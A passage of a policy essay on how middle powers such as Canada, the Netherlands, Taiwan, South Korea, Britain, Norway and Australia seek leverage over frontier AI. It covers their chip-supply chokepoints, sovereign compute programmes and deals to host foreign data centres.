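The two aims can conflict. Canadian-owned computing is harder for another government to cut off. But the Council on Foreign Relations warns that it will be smaller and probably more expensive than what American companies offer, and that building it takes money away from AI adoption. Meta alone has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, more than six times Ottawa's C$2 billion compute programme. A small manufacturer trying AI for the first time may care far more about price than about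 who owns the servers.

Some Canadian critics think the government has not gone far enough. An article in the magazine Policy Options argues that officials still treat the dispute with Washington as a temporary trade problem. Marijan, in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, writes that AI for All recognises Canada's dependence on foreign infrastructure but largely ignores the international and security conditions that will determine whether the plan works. The government is still courting American companies. In September it persuaded 23 firms, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, to promise that their Canadian data centres would not raise power prices or waste water (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*).

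### Is a data centre with American chips sovereign?

Putting a data centre in Canada offers little protection from US law if an American company runs it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American company stores in Canada. The company must also obey American export controls and sanctions. Canada's first large federal award to Cohere, up to C$240 million in 2024, was for computing at a new Canadian data centre that the American cloud company CoreWeave was to run.

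Canadian ownership deals with much of this problem, and the government has begun to insist on it more firmly. In late November it began to favour Canadian-owned clouds in the fund that pays for companies' computing time (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds*). These clouds will still use American-designed chips, so an export ban would gradually weaken them, as it would Noetra's cluster in Japan. The government acknowledges that factories abroad make almost all such chips, and no Canadian programme would change that soon.

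Mullin and his co-author Jaxson Khan define sovereignty as the ability to make economic and political decisions without coercion from foreign technology suppliers (Digital Journal). By that standard, a Canadian-owned data centre does not make Canada independent of the United States, though it gives the country time in a crisis and protects its records from foreign courts.

Another article in Policy Options (2026) proposes the more practical test of whether a hospital, tax agency or emergency office could keep working through a cyberattack or an export ban. An expensive cluster with few users would fail, whoever owned the building. Passing requires reserved capacity and rehearsed plans for switching suppliers, but not a frontier model. A third Policy Options article proposes that Canada own a cloud for its most sensitive public data and share the cost of larger computing projects with allies,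 since it cannot match the hyperscalers' spending.

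## How much bargaining power do Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chip suppliers have?

The data centres that Japan, South Korea and Canada are building will run mostly on Nvidia chips, so an American export ban could stop their expansion. But Nvidia only designs its chips, and relies on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to make them or to supply the machines and materials. Google and Amazon rely on the same companies for the AI chips they design. If any of these four places stopped its exports, American frontier developers would eventually run short of new computing power. None of the four governments has publicly threatened to do this, and their record with smaller export restrictions helps to explain why.

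### From a blank wafer to an AI chip

Each of the Rubin chips that Noetra plans to install in Japan begins as part of a wafer of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half the world's wafers. A machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist over the wafer. The coating must be extremely pure, and a chipmaker that changes the recipe has to spend months testing the new one.

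The wafer then enters a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that generate and control it well enough for mass production. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to create the light, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it. A competitor would have to reproduce ASML's network of specialised suppliers as well as the machine.

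TSMC repeats the coating, exposure and etching for dozens of layers over about three months. A tiny error at any stage can ruin the chip, and TSMC has learned to avoid such errors by making more advanced chips than anyone else. Finally, it packages two finished processors with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack contains a dozen or so memory chips with vertical wires running through them, and a fault in one can spoil the whole stack.

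TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). These figures include older and simpler chips, so TSMC's share of AI processors is higher. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung's share of revenue has risen to 33 per cent, narrowing SK hynix's lead (EconoTimes, 2026, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*).

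| Step | Main suppliers | World share | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None in commercial use |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | about 90% | South Korean and American companies |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% | Samsung, Intel |
| HBM | SK Hynix (50%) and Samsung (33%), South Korea | just over 80% | Micron, United States (18%) |

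Market share can shift quickly between companies in the same country. Samsung had 21 per cent of HBM revenue in the first quarter, but the investment bank Bernstein estimated that it overtook SK Hynix in the third, earning $8.7 billion from HBM to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Nvidia can therefore use each company as leverage in bargaining with the other, but it cannot easily do without South Korea.

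### When does a chokepoint give a state leverage?

The best-known theory of this kind of power is in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman. They argue that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. For example, SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service for banks, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions by 2016. A state with authority over such a hub can gather information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

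A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it direct the hub. Farrell and Newman point out that the European Union lacked a strong central sanctions agency and could control SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously. They think few governments besides the American one can use this kind of power well, although others may be able to cause disruption.

The theory fits chips imperfectly. Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, whereas chipmakers buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines because nobody else can make them. If a rival built a better machine, each chipmaker could switch without waiting for the others. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) goes further, arguing that semiconductors show how hard it is to weaponise a supply chain. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* says that "choke point" has no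 clear definition and that few people outside policy circles expect one to last.

Part of the confusion about suppliers' bargaining power comes from market share, which Dallas (2024) identifies as the usual measure of a chokepoint. Market share shows who sells a product today, but a customer under threat needs to know how long replacing the supplier would take. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* includes the difficulty of substitution in its test of a country's exposure.

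A supplier's bargaining power depends partly on how long its customers would go without supplies after a cut-off. If a customer's stocks run out before it finds a replacement, it loses its monthly loss multiplied by the number of months in between. It has an economic reason to give in only if the supplier's demand would cost less than that. A company with 95 per cent of the market therefore gives its government little leverage if customers can replace it in six months and keep five months of stock, because they would go without supplies for only one month.

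A supplier's bargaining power also depends on how much it would lose by restricting exports. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, argues that control of a hub makes a government more likely to attempt coercion but not more likely to succeed. Targets prepare for threats, find ways around them and sometimes accept great hardship rather than give in.

A chokepoint gives a government leverage only if the customer has no quick substitute and the government can control the company. The customer must also believe that the government would accept the lost sales from cutting off supply, and the government must be able to tolerate the customer's retaliation.

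### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

Japan tested these conditions in July 2019, when it began requiring a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials: photoresist for EUV machines, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, and a plastic film for screens. The Japanese government cited concerns about South Korea's controls on sensitive goods, but the restrictions looked like retaliation because South Korea's highest court had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

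Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing chips, although they seemed very exposed because Japan supplied about 90 per cent of the photoresist and most of the purest hydrogen fluoride. Japanese officials approved the first exports within about a month, while the Korean companies used their stocks and looked for other suppliers. South Korea's government paid for research into domestic materials.

Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers suffered most. South Korean imports of their product fell by about 86 per cent between 2018 and 2020, as Korean companies learned to purify it themselves. Photoresist was much harder to replace, and South Korea kept buying most of it from Japan. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes, and the South Korean government nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence.

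Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. Japan's government had wanted an arrangement like this, but the offer came almost four years after the restrictions began and had more to do with the change of president than with any shortage of chemicals.

The threat was weak because Japan never seemed willing to stop the exports altogether. That would have hurt its own chemical companies and the many Japanese manufacturers that needed Korean memory. The case fits well with a wider paradox that Drezner describes. Governments are keenest to sanction rivals they expect to quarrel with again, but those rivals are the least willing to give in, because a concession would weaken them in the next dispute.

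His other example is China's decision to withhold rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from Japan in 2010. He says this weakened China's power in the long term, a judgement that now looks too optimistic. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, car factories ran short within weeks, and the restrictions helped China win a trade truce with the United States. Buyers had kept returning to China, the cheapest supplier. A country can use a chokepoint without losing it, but it helps to have China's control over companies and tolerance for retaliation.

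### The Netherlands and ASML

The Dutch government can control ASML's exports by refusing licences, but it has used this power mostly to support American policy. In 2019, after American lobbying, it did not renew a licence for ASML to send an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it restricted exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan imposed its own limits on chipmaking equipment. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) describes both governments as having acted under American pressure.

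The United States could apply that pressure partly because its export laws apply to products made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, American officials can require a licence for a foreign-made item if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software, even if the item never enters the United States. A separate rule covers foreign products in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value. That share is usually 25 per cent, but in 2023 the US government cut it to zero for some lithography machines. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, so it cannot easily avoid American parts.

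In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for two older ASML models that this change had covered. Dutch officials regained the licensing decisions, but the machines remained restricted. This was a small gain in sovereignty and probably made little difference to Chinese buyers.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would leave the Dutch less freedom to set their own export controls. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from allies that refused. The bill would cover more DUV machines and the maintenance of those already in China.

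China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, so the company has a lot to lose from restrictions on sales there. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the familiar argument to investors and officials that restrictions make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Farrell and Newman made a similar prediction in 2019, after an American ban on the Chinese company ZTE led China's government to rethink its dependence on foreign chips.

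By June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss the US bill on ASML exports (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). In November the foreign ministry called measures with such foreign reach "unacceptable between partners". Congress may not pass the bill until next year (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*). The delay gives the Dutch more time to negotiate, but although the Netherlands has the world's only EUV supplier, it is still trying to persuade American legislators to let it set its own export policy.

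If the Dutch government wanted to put pressure on American customers through ASML, the quickest way would be to stop maintenance and spare parts, because existing machines would keep working for a time without new deliveries. American officials could then block the light sources ASML gets from San Diego, restrict exports of AI chips to the Netherlands or question America's commitment to European defence. The Dutch government also has to keep ASML content. In 2024 it promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around Eindhoven after the company suggested that it might expand abroad.

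The Dutch have already faced damaging retaliation in a dispute over chips. In September 2025 the government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order about seven weeks after issuing it. Nexperia's chips are cheap and far less advanced than ASML's machines, but carmakers could not replace them quickly enough.

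### Taiwan, TSMC and the silicon shield

Taiwan's AI strategy relies mostly on its existing hardware industry, which makes most of the world's AI servers and chips. The government's Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects, announced in 2025, are meant to create 500,000 jobs and more than NT$15 trillion (about $500 billion) of economic value by 2040. They cover computing centres, robotics, quantum technology and silicon photonics. Taiwan also has a public language-model project, TAIDE, which adapted open-weight models from the American company Meta to suit the local language and culture, but it is modest compared with South Korea's effort.

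Taiwan's government can influence TSMC in several ways. Its development fund owns about 6 per cent of the company, and officials must approve TSMC's large investments abroad. They have long required its overseas factories to use older processes than the best ones in Taiwan. In late 2025 they described a stricter rule, under which a foreign factory must be at least two generations behind. The rule keeps the most valuable production and research in Taiwan, but it also means a war or earthquake could stop all of it at once.

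American law has sometimes mattered more to TSMC than Taiwanese law. In 2020 the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for China's Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. The rule covered TSMC because its factories used American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within months.

In September 2025 Taiwan tried to use chips to put diplomatic pressure on South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave the capital. Taiwan restricted chip exports to the country, but suspended the restrictions two days later so that the two sides could talk. South Africa could buy many ordinary chips elsewhere, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if Taiwan withheld the most advanced ones.

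Taiwan's most important use of its chips is defensive. Since the journalist Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, many people have argued that chip factories protect the island because China and the United States both need the chips, so China would hesitate to attack and the United States would help to defend Taiwan.

Pham and Scholten instead attribute Taiwan's protection to TSMC's dependence on Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American design software. If TSMC could operate without these suppliers, they argue, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and catch up at once. The dependence makes an invasion unprofitable, in their view. They compare the arrangement to a Roman *testudo*, in which soldiers locked their shields together. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

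Their version is more convincing than the original, but it still assumes that chips would strongly influence a decision about war. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and its leaders might accept enormous economic losses to enforce it. A blockade would also be harder to deter, as Pham and Scholten concede. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and keeps only about 11 days of natural gas in storage.

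American policy may be weakening the shield. Export controls have already cut China off from the best AI chips, so it has less to lose if TSMC's factories in Taiwan stop. The more chips TSMC makes in the United States, the less Americans would lose too. Pham and Scholten support TSMC's Arizona factories as a sensible way to spread risk, but warn against trying to rebuild the whole supply chain in the United States.

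In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, proposed moving enough chip production to the United States for American factories to supply half of the chips Americans need. Taiwan's negotiators rejected an explicit split. Earlier that year, in March, TSMC had raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion.

The United States and Taiwan reached a deal in January 2026. The United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent, and to let chipmakers that build American factories import large quantities of chips without paying its separate chip tariffs. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United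 States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that this was impossible.

Taiwan probably did better than a country without chips would have, and it kept its limits on exporting new processes. But it used its bargaining power to reduce US tariffs, and it paid with investment that may make the island less important. Because it needs American weapons, it would have struggled to leave the talks.

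TSMC, by contrast, can bargain very effectively for itself. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that the company asserted its power over customers more openly after record third-quarter earnings. Its decisions about how many factories to build and which customers to serve first affect how quickly frontier developers can expand. But these are business decisions, and Taiwan's government does not use them to influence how anyone trains a model.

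### Could South Korea withhold its memory?

An HBM embargo might cost South Korea less than it first appears. SK Hynix had revenue of more than 100 trillion won ($75 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of 80 per cent, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026). Bernstein estimates that HBM brought in only about a tenth of that revenue. Ordinary memory is also scarce, so SK Hynix could move some production to it if the government stopped HBM exports. 권 reports that the company moved some production to other types of memory earlier in the year, when it had trouble getting its newest HBM approved.

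But SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and breaking them would damage its reputation for years. Micron would gain a captive market and probably American subsidies to expand. South Korea also depends on American troops and on the Nvidia chips that its government and companies have ordered. If the dispute spread to ordinary memory, it would put at risk the chip taxes that finance South Korea's new Future Fund, which in turn finances its frontier AI project.

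The American government already restricts South Korea's HBM exports. In December 2024 it used the foreign direct product rule to limit HBM sales to China, including sales of Korean-made HBM. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring advanced equipment into their large factories in China.

### Restraint, more bottlenecks or replacement?

Brookings argues that American technology companies need lithography machines, materials and memory from abroad just as other countries need American chips and models. It advises middle powers not to use these supplies as leverage, because this mutual dependence already gives everyone a reason for restraint.

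That explains why no country has started an all-out embargo, but the United States has shown less restraint than its allied suppliers. American officials have repeatedly used tariffs and export rules against these suppliers, which have mostly responded by negotiating exemptions or adopting similar restrictions. Many have also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. They seem to have enough power to get better terms, but not enough to refuse to negotiate.

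Leicht, more ambitiously, wants middle powers to occupy more bottlenecks. Chatham House similarly suggests that governments audit their supply chains, concentrate investment in one or two areas and take powers to block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. The last step matters because a government gains little from a bottleneck it cannot control. For example, Arm, whose processor designs are used in most of the world's smartphones, has its headquarters in Cambridge, but Japan's SoftBank owns most of its shares.

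New bottlenecks also take a long time to create. ASML needed about two decades to make EUV machines ready for mass production, with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Chatham House acknowledges that nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s. Britain's support for inference chips and photonics is a reasonable long-term gamble, but it will not give ministers leverage soon.

The third view is that the United States or China could replace these suppliers within years if its leaders decided that national survival depended on AI. Middle powers would then have a temporary advantage at best, and using it would encourage the superpowers to end it sooner. The United States already has Micron, Intel, TSMC's Arizona factories and ASML's light-source plant. China has further to go, and Pham and Scholten cite assessments that it will not have a working EUV machine of its own before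 2030. Even TSMC, with its experience and money, took more than three years to bring its first Arizona factory from groundbreaking to mass production, though engineers with capable AI systems may work faster.

The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so if the supply of new chips stopped for two years, developers would then have about one-eleventh of the compute they would otherwise have had. The suppliers could therefore slow frontier AI, at least once, if their governments were willing to accept the consequences.

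Chip suppliers would find it much harder to change how a particular company trains its models. ASML sells machines to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia sells them to cloud companies, and the cloud companies rent them to developers. If the Dutch government wanted to make OpenAI test a model more carefully, it would have to block exports of machines that also make chips for OpenAI's competitors, European hospitals and its own computers.

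## What does a country gain by hosting foreign data centres?

Most middle powers have no equivalent of ASML or TSMC, but many can offer developers land, electricity and a stable government. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will probably need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The United States will struggle to supply its share because new power sources there waited an average of five years for a grid connection in 2023, and legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centres.

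Developers also build abroad because some countries require companies to process sensitive data locally, and because services such as live translation work better when the computers are nearby. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht adds that developers want to spread their political risk, because a backlash in one country could otherwise threaten all their capacity.

Speed matters more to data centre owners than cheap land or tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt site in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, a one-year delay costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the site's value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South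 Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates are rough and leave out early planning and land permits, but the ranking of the countries is probably right.

### What would a one-gigawatt site bring?

The capital cost would be roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that data centres with about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts, would cost $275 billion to $300 billion. These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses and include a premium for inexperienced builders. His ratio of chips to power is close to that of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which ran an estimated 100,000 chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025.

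| Item | Rough figure for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 to 600,000 |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $40 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical systems | $10 billion |
| Electricity at full power all year | 8.8 terawatt-hours |
| Share of national electricity | about 3% in Britain or Australia, 5 to 6% in Norway |
| Permanent jobs | from about 100 to 1,700 |

Bank of America found that computing equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, or $40 billion of a $50 billion project. Nearly all of that $40 billion would go to foreign suppliers, unless the host were South Korea or Taiwan, whose companies would earn some of it back. Equipment's share of spending rises over time, because chips wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. If the owner replaced the equipment every four years at the same cost, it would spend $120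 billion on equipment over twelve years and $10 billion on the site, so equipment would account for about 92 per cent of the total. The host does not lose that money if a foreign company pays, but most of an announced "$50 billion investment" would be spent on imports.

The range for jobs comes from published estimates for Abilene, which is slightly larger. Even 1,700 jobs would mean about $30 million of investment per job. Construction employs several thousand people, but only for a few years.

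Tax could be worth more. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a gigawatt of new chips could earn about $24 billion a year in rental fees. But a multinational can pay its local subsidiary a fee slightly above cost to run the servers, so that most of the profit is recorded in another country. Local electricity companies would have a more dependable income, of almost $900 million a year at $100 per megawatt-hour.

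Phillips-Robins and colleagues also make a longer-term argument for hosting. If AI moves income from workers to companies, governments that depend on taxing wages will need something else to tax, and data centres are hard to move. This is a good reason not to give up the tax revenue in advance, as India has done with a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators. They think subsidies for such a profitable industry are usually a waste of money, and would rather governments shortened the wait for electricity.

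### Who controls the computers?

A foreign data centre may have a local operator, an American tenant and customers anywhere in the world. At Loughton in Essex, for example, the British company Nscale planned to build and run the site, and Microsoft planned to rent the computing power. British officials would have controlled planning permission and the grid connection, but Microsoft would have decided whose work ran on the chips.

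The CLOUD Act would have covered Microsoft's data there, as it covers data that American companies store in Canada. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let each side's investigators request data directly from the other's companies, but these agreements do not exempt data held on British or Australian soil. The Act covers only access to data. To turn off a data centre, American officials would use sanctions or export controls, as they did in June 2026 with Anthropic's models.

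A host country can tax the operator, inspect the building, require sensitive data to stay in the country and make the operator work with local companies. Chatham House calls the result "partial sovereignty gains". The most useful condition might be that the operator reserves some of the site's computing capacity for the host. A tenth of a one-gigawatt site would be 50,000 to 60,000 chips, about twice as many as Noetra plans to install in Japan, though Noetra's will be a newer type. A government would have to negotiate this before construction, while the developer still needs its permission.

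Seizing the whole site in a crisis would be of limited use. The government would get working chips and could run open-weight models on them for hospitals or the armed forces. It would probably not get the developer's own models, because the company could withdraw the encryption keys and stop sending updates. It would also need engineers who knew the system, and Washington could block spare parts and replacement chips. Foreign powers can retaliate quickly, as the Dutch government found during the seven weeks it controlled important decisions at Nexperia.

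Phillips-Robins and colleagues see more potential in the threat to switch capacity off. They compare large hosts to members of the oil cartel OPEC, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could be enough to cause serious harm if a government could credibly take it offline. One gigawatt would be about 1 per cent of the world total in 2030, so a host would need several gigawatts. It would also have to accept outages in its own AI services and the loss of future investment. Oil exporters can usually sell their oil to other buyers after an embargo, but an idle data centre earns nothing while its chips lose value.

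A host country could plausibly have a substantial say over safety tests and permitted uses for services that a company sells there. Its influence over training is doubtful, because a developer can train its next model elsewhere. A government that imposed strict conditions might lose the project.

Hosting also carries a military risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Britain and Australia are much further from Iran, but a data centre there that mattered to American power would be an obvious target in a war between the United States and China.

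### Stargate UK and Loughton

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale planned to install 8,000 chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later. At Leicht's ratio, 31,000 chips need only 50 to 60 megawatts, about a tenth of what ministers want from a single AI Growth Zone. According to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*, part of the aim was "sovereign compute" that would keep sensitive data in Britain. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding with the government, and such memorandums rarely oblige anyone to build anything.

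On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed. Its complaint about regulation was mainly about copyright. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) linked the pause to a wider effort to control spending before OpenAI sold shares to the public. That effort gave the company a reason to blame British conditions rather than its own finances.

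The complaint about energy was still reasonable, because British industrial electricity has recently cost about four times as much as American. In the Carnegie model, raising the electricity price by an amount equal to the American price costs a 100-megawatt site $441 million. Paying four times the American price would therefore add about $1.3 billion, more than a two-year delay would cost. Large buyers can negotiate discounts, but power prices matter more for Britain than for most countries in the model, where they are secondary.

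Preparation also seems to have been poor. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where a supercomputer was supposed to go, and no evidence of construction.

The Loughton data centre, which the companies also promoted alongside the UK–US technology deal, was a larger project. Microsoft and Nscale had planned to install about 23,000 of Nvidia's newest chips there, but Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out (BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026)). Nscale had hoped to open the site in 2027. It remains committed to the £2 billion project but cannot get enough grid power until the 2030s (Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton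 AI data centre* (2026)). Microsoft was the only announced customer (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026)). Its reasons for leaving are not public, but the long wait for electricity may have been one of them.

Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in the week of the state visit. The company had started building it well before the two governments agreed their deal, so it is little evidence of what the deal achieved.

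### Stargate Norway

Norway has lost OpenAI as a direct tenant but is still getting the data centre. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt site at Narvik, in the Arctic, that would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and OpenAI as one of its first customers. OpenAI negotiated for about half of the capacity but never completed the deal, according to Quartz (2026).

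Microsoft replaced OpenAI at the Stargate Norway data centre. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips from Nscale, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at Narvik. OpenAI told ITPro that it would use computing power in Norway through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026).

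Construction in Narvik is behind the original schedule. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the builder Hent has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and expects to finish in 2027. Narvik's cheap hydropower makes it fairly easy to replace one tenant with another. But even Norway is running short of grid connections. Nscale wants to build a site of up to one gigawatt further south, but *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that the queue is full and others would have to leave it first.

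Nscale's largest reported contract is for a site in West Virginia, not Britain or Norway. In August it agreed to supply about 460 megawatts from there for $45 billion, reportedly to Anthropic (Digi.no's *Bloomberg* (2026)). A British data-centre company can evidently attract frontier AI companies as customers, but they may prefer an American site.

### Compute-for-access

In 2025 Leicht doubted that most middle powers should build data centres. In *Datacenter Delusions*, he questioned whether they knew what they would do with the capacity, and elsewhere he called the business "unattractive" for them because the great powers and the Gulf states could use it better. He has since found a better reason to host data centres, compute-for-access, in which a country helps a developer build them quickly and the developer guarantees access parity. Under access parity, the country's market gets the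 same models at the same time as the American market.

He told 80,000 Hours that a host would need to deliver a large site in about 18 to 24 months, and that a gigawatt in one to two years would be a strong offer. He prefers agreements with companies to agreements with the US government, which can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute, as it did when it brought food standards into its technology talks with Britain. A developer that had signed such a contract and invested billions would have a reason to lobby Washington on its host's behalf. If US officials planned to restrict exports of a model, Anthropic and Nvidia could request exemptions for the countries where they had data centres.

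Few middle powers can meet his timetable. By the Phillips-Robins estimates, typical British and South Korean projects take well over two years, even at a tenth of the size. Faster approvals would help, but Loughton shows that planning reform achieves little if the grid has no spare power. Leicht acknowledges that no data-centre deal has yet included an access guarantee.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, raised the more serious objection that developers would have to obey a US government order to cut off foreign customers, and that the government would be most likely to issue one when the models were most valuable. Leicht replied that the June directive treated allies and Americans alike, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable to Americans too. He wants insurance against American companies being able to buy a model that allied ones cannot. If a model is safe enough to sell across the United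 States without strict checks on buyers, he argues, the security case for excluding Britain or Japan is weak, and some lobbying might be enough to win an exemption. For models that only selected organisations may use, he thinks shared security standards would matter more than data centres.

This is a reasonable answer to a narrower problem than the one Reed described, because it gives a host some protection against discrimination but none against a general shutdown. Washington might also favour American companies for commercial reasons, in which case a developer lobbying for the host would be working against its own domestic customers. Leicht himself wrote in *The Moonshot* that economic interdependence does not truly bind the present US administration. If he is right, a developer's lobbying would help the host but guarantee nothing. Even perfect parity would give the host only the right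 to buy finished models, with no influence over how the developer trained them.

### Australia's strategy

Australia has more to offer a developer than most middle powers do. It has plenty of land and sunshine, a close military alliance with the United States, and customers far from American and Gulf data centres. In December 2025 Anthony Albanese's Labor government published a National AI Plan that aims to attract investment, spread the benefits of AI and keep Australians safe. Ministers dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws. They also allocated A$29.9 million to a new AI safety institute.

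The government promised faster regulatory treatment for data centres that serve the "national interest". Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this would include funding renewable energy and sharing benefits with local communities. They consider this a good model because it costs taxpayers little and gives companies the speed they want most. A company that refuses the conditions can still apply, but it doesn't get the faster treatment. The conditions mainly address the burdens a data centre places on the local area, rather than the country's access to frontier models.

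American companies have promised large data centre projects in Australia. Amazon plans to spend A$20 billion on data centres there between 2025 and 2029. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC signed a memorandum of understanding for a A$7 billion site in western Sydney, the same kind of document that supported Stargate UK. But in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI chip cluster known to be operating in Australia. They expect the country's planned gigawatt-scale projects, at best, to match what the industry leaders built years earlier.

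The Australian government has obtained firmer terms where it is the customer. In 2024 it agreed to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion over a decade for a cloud to hold top-secret intelligence and defence data in purpose-built data centres. Australia's critical-infrastructure law also lets ministers give orders to important data-centre operators during a serious incident. These arrangements give the country reserved capacity and some emergency control, although it still depends on an American supplier.

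Australia is a less attractive place to train models than to run them, because in October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training like Japan's. Australian writers and musicians had campaigned hard against the exception. Leicht expects developers to run models abroad rather than train them there, so the decision need not ruin Australia's chances as a host.

Disputes over power and water may be harder to settle. Australian data centres used about 4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 2 per cent of the main eastern grid's supply. A single one-gigawatt site could use more than twice as much as all of those centres combined. Sydney's water utility has forecast that data centres could need up to 250 million litres a day by 2035. Residents near sites in Sydney and Melbourne also object to the noise and diesel generators. Requiring developers to pay for new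 solar and wind farms addresses part of the complaint about power. But if developers must wait for those farms and their transmission lines, Australia will find it harder to meet the 18-to-24-month timeline that Leicht's bargain requires.

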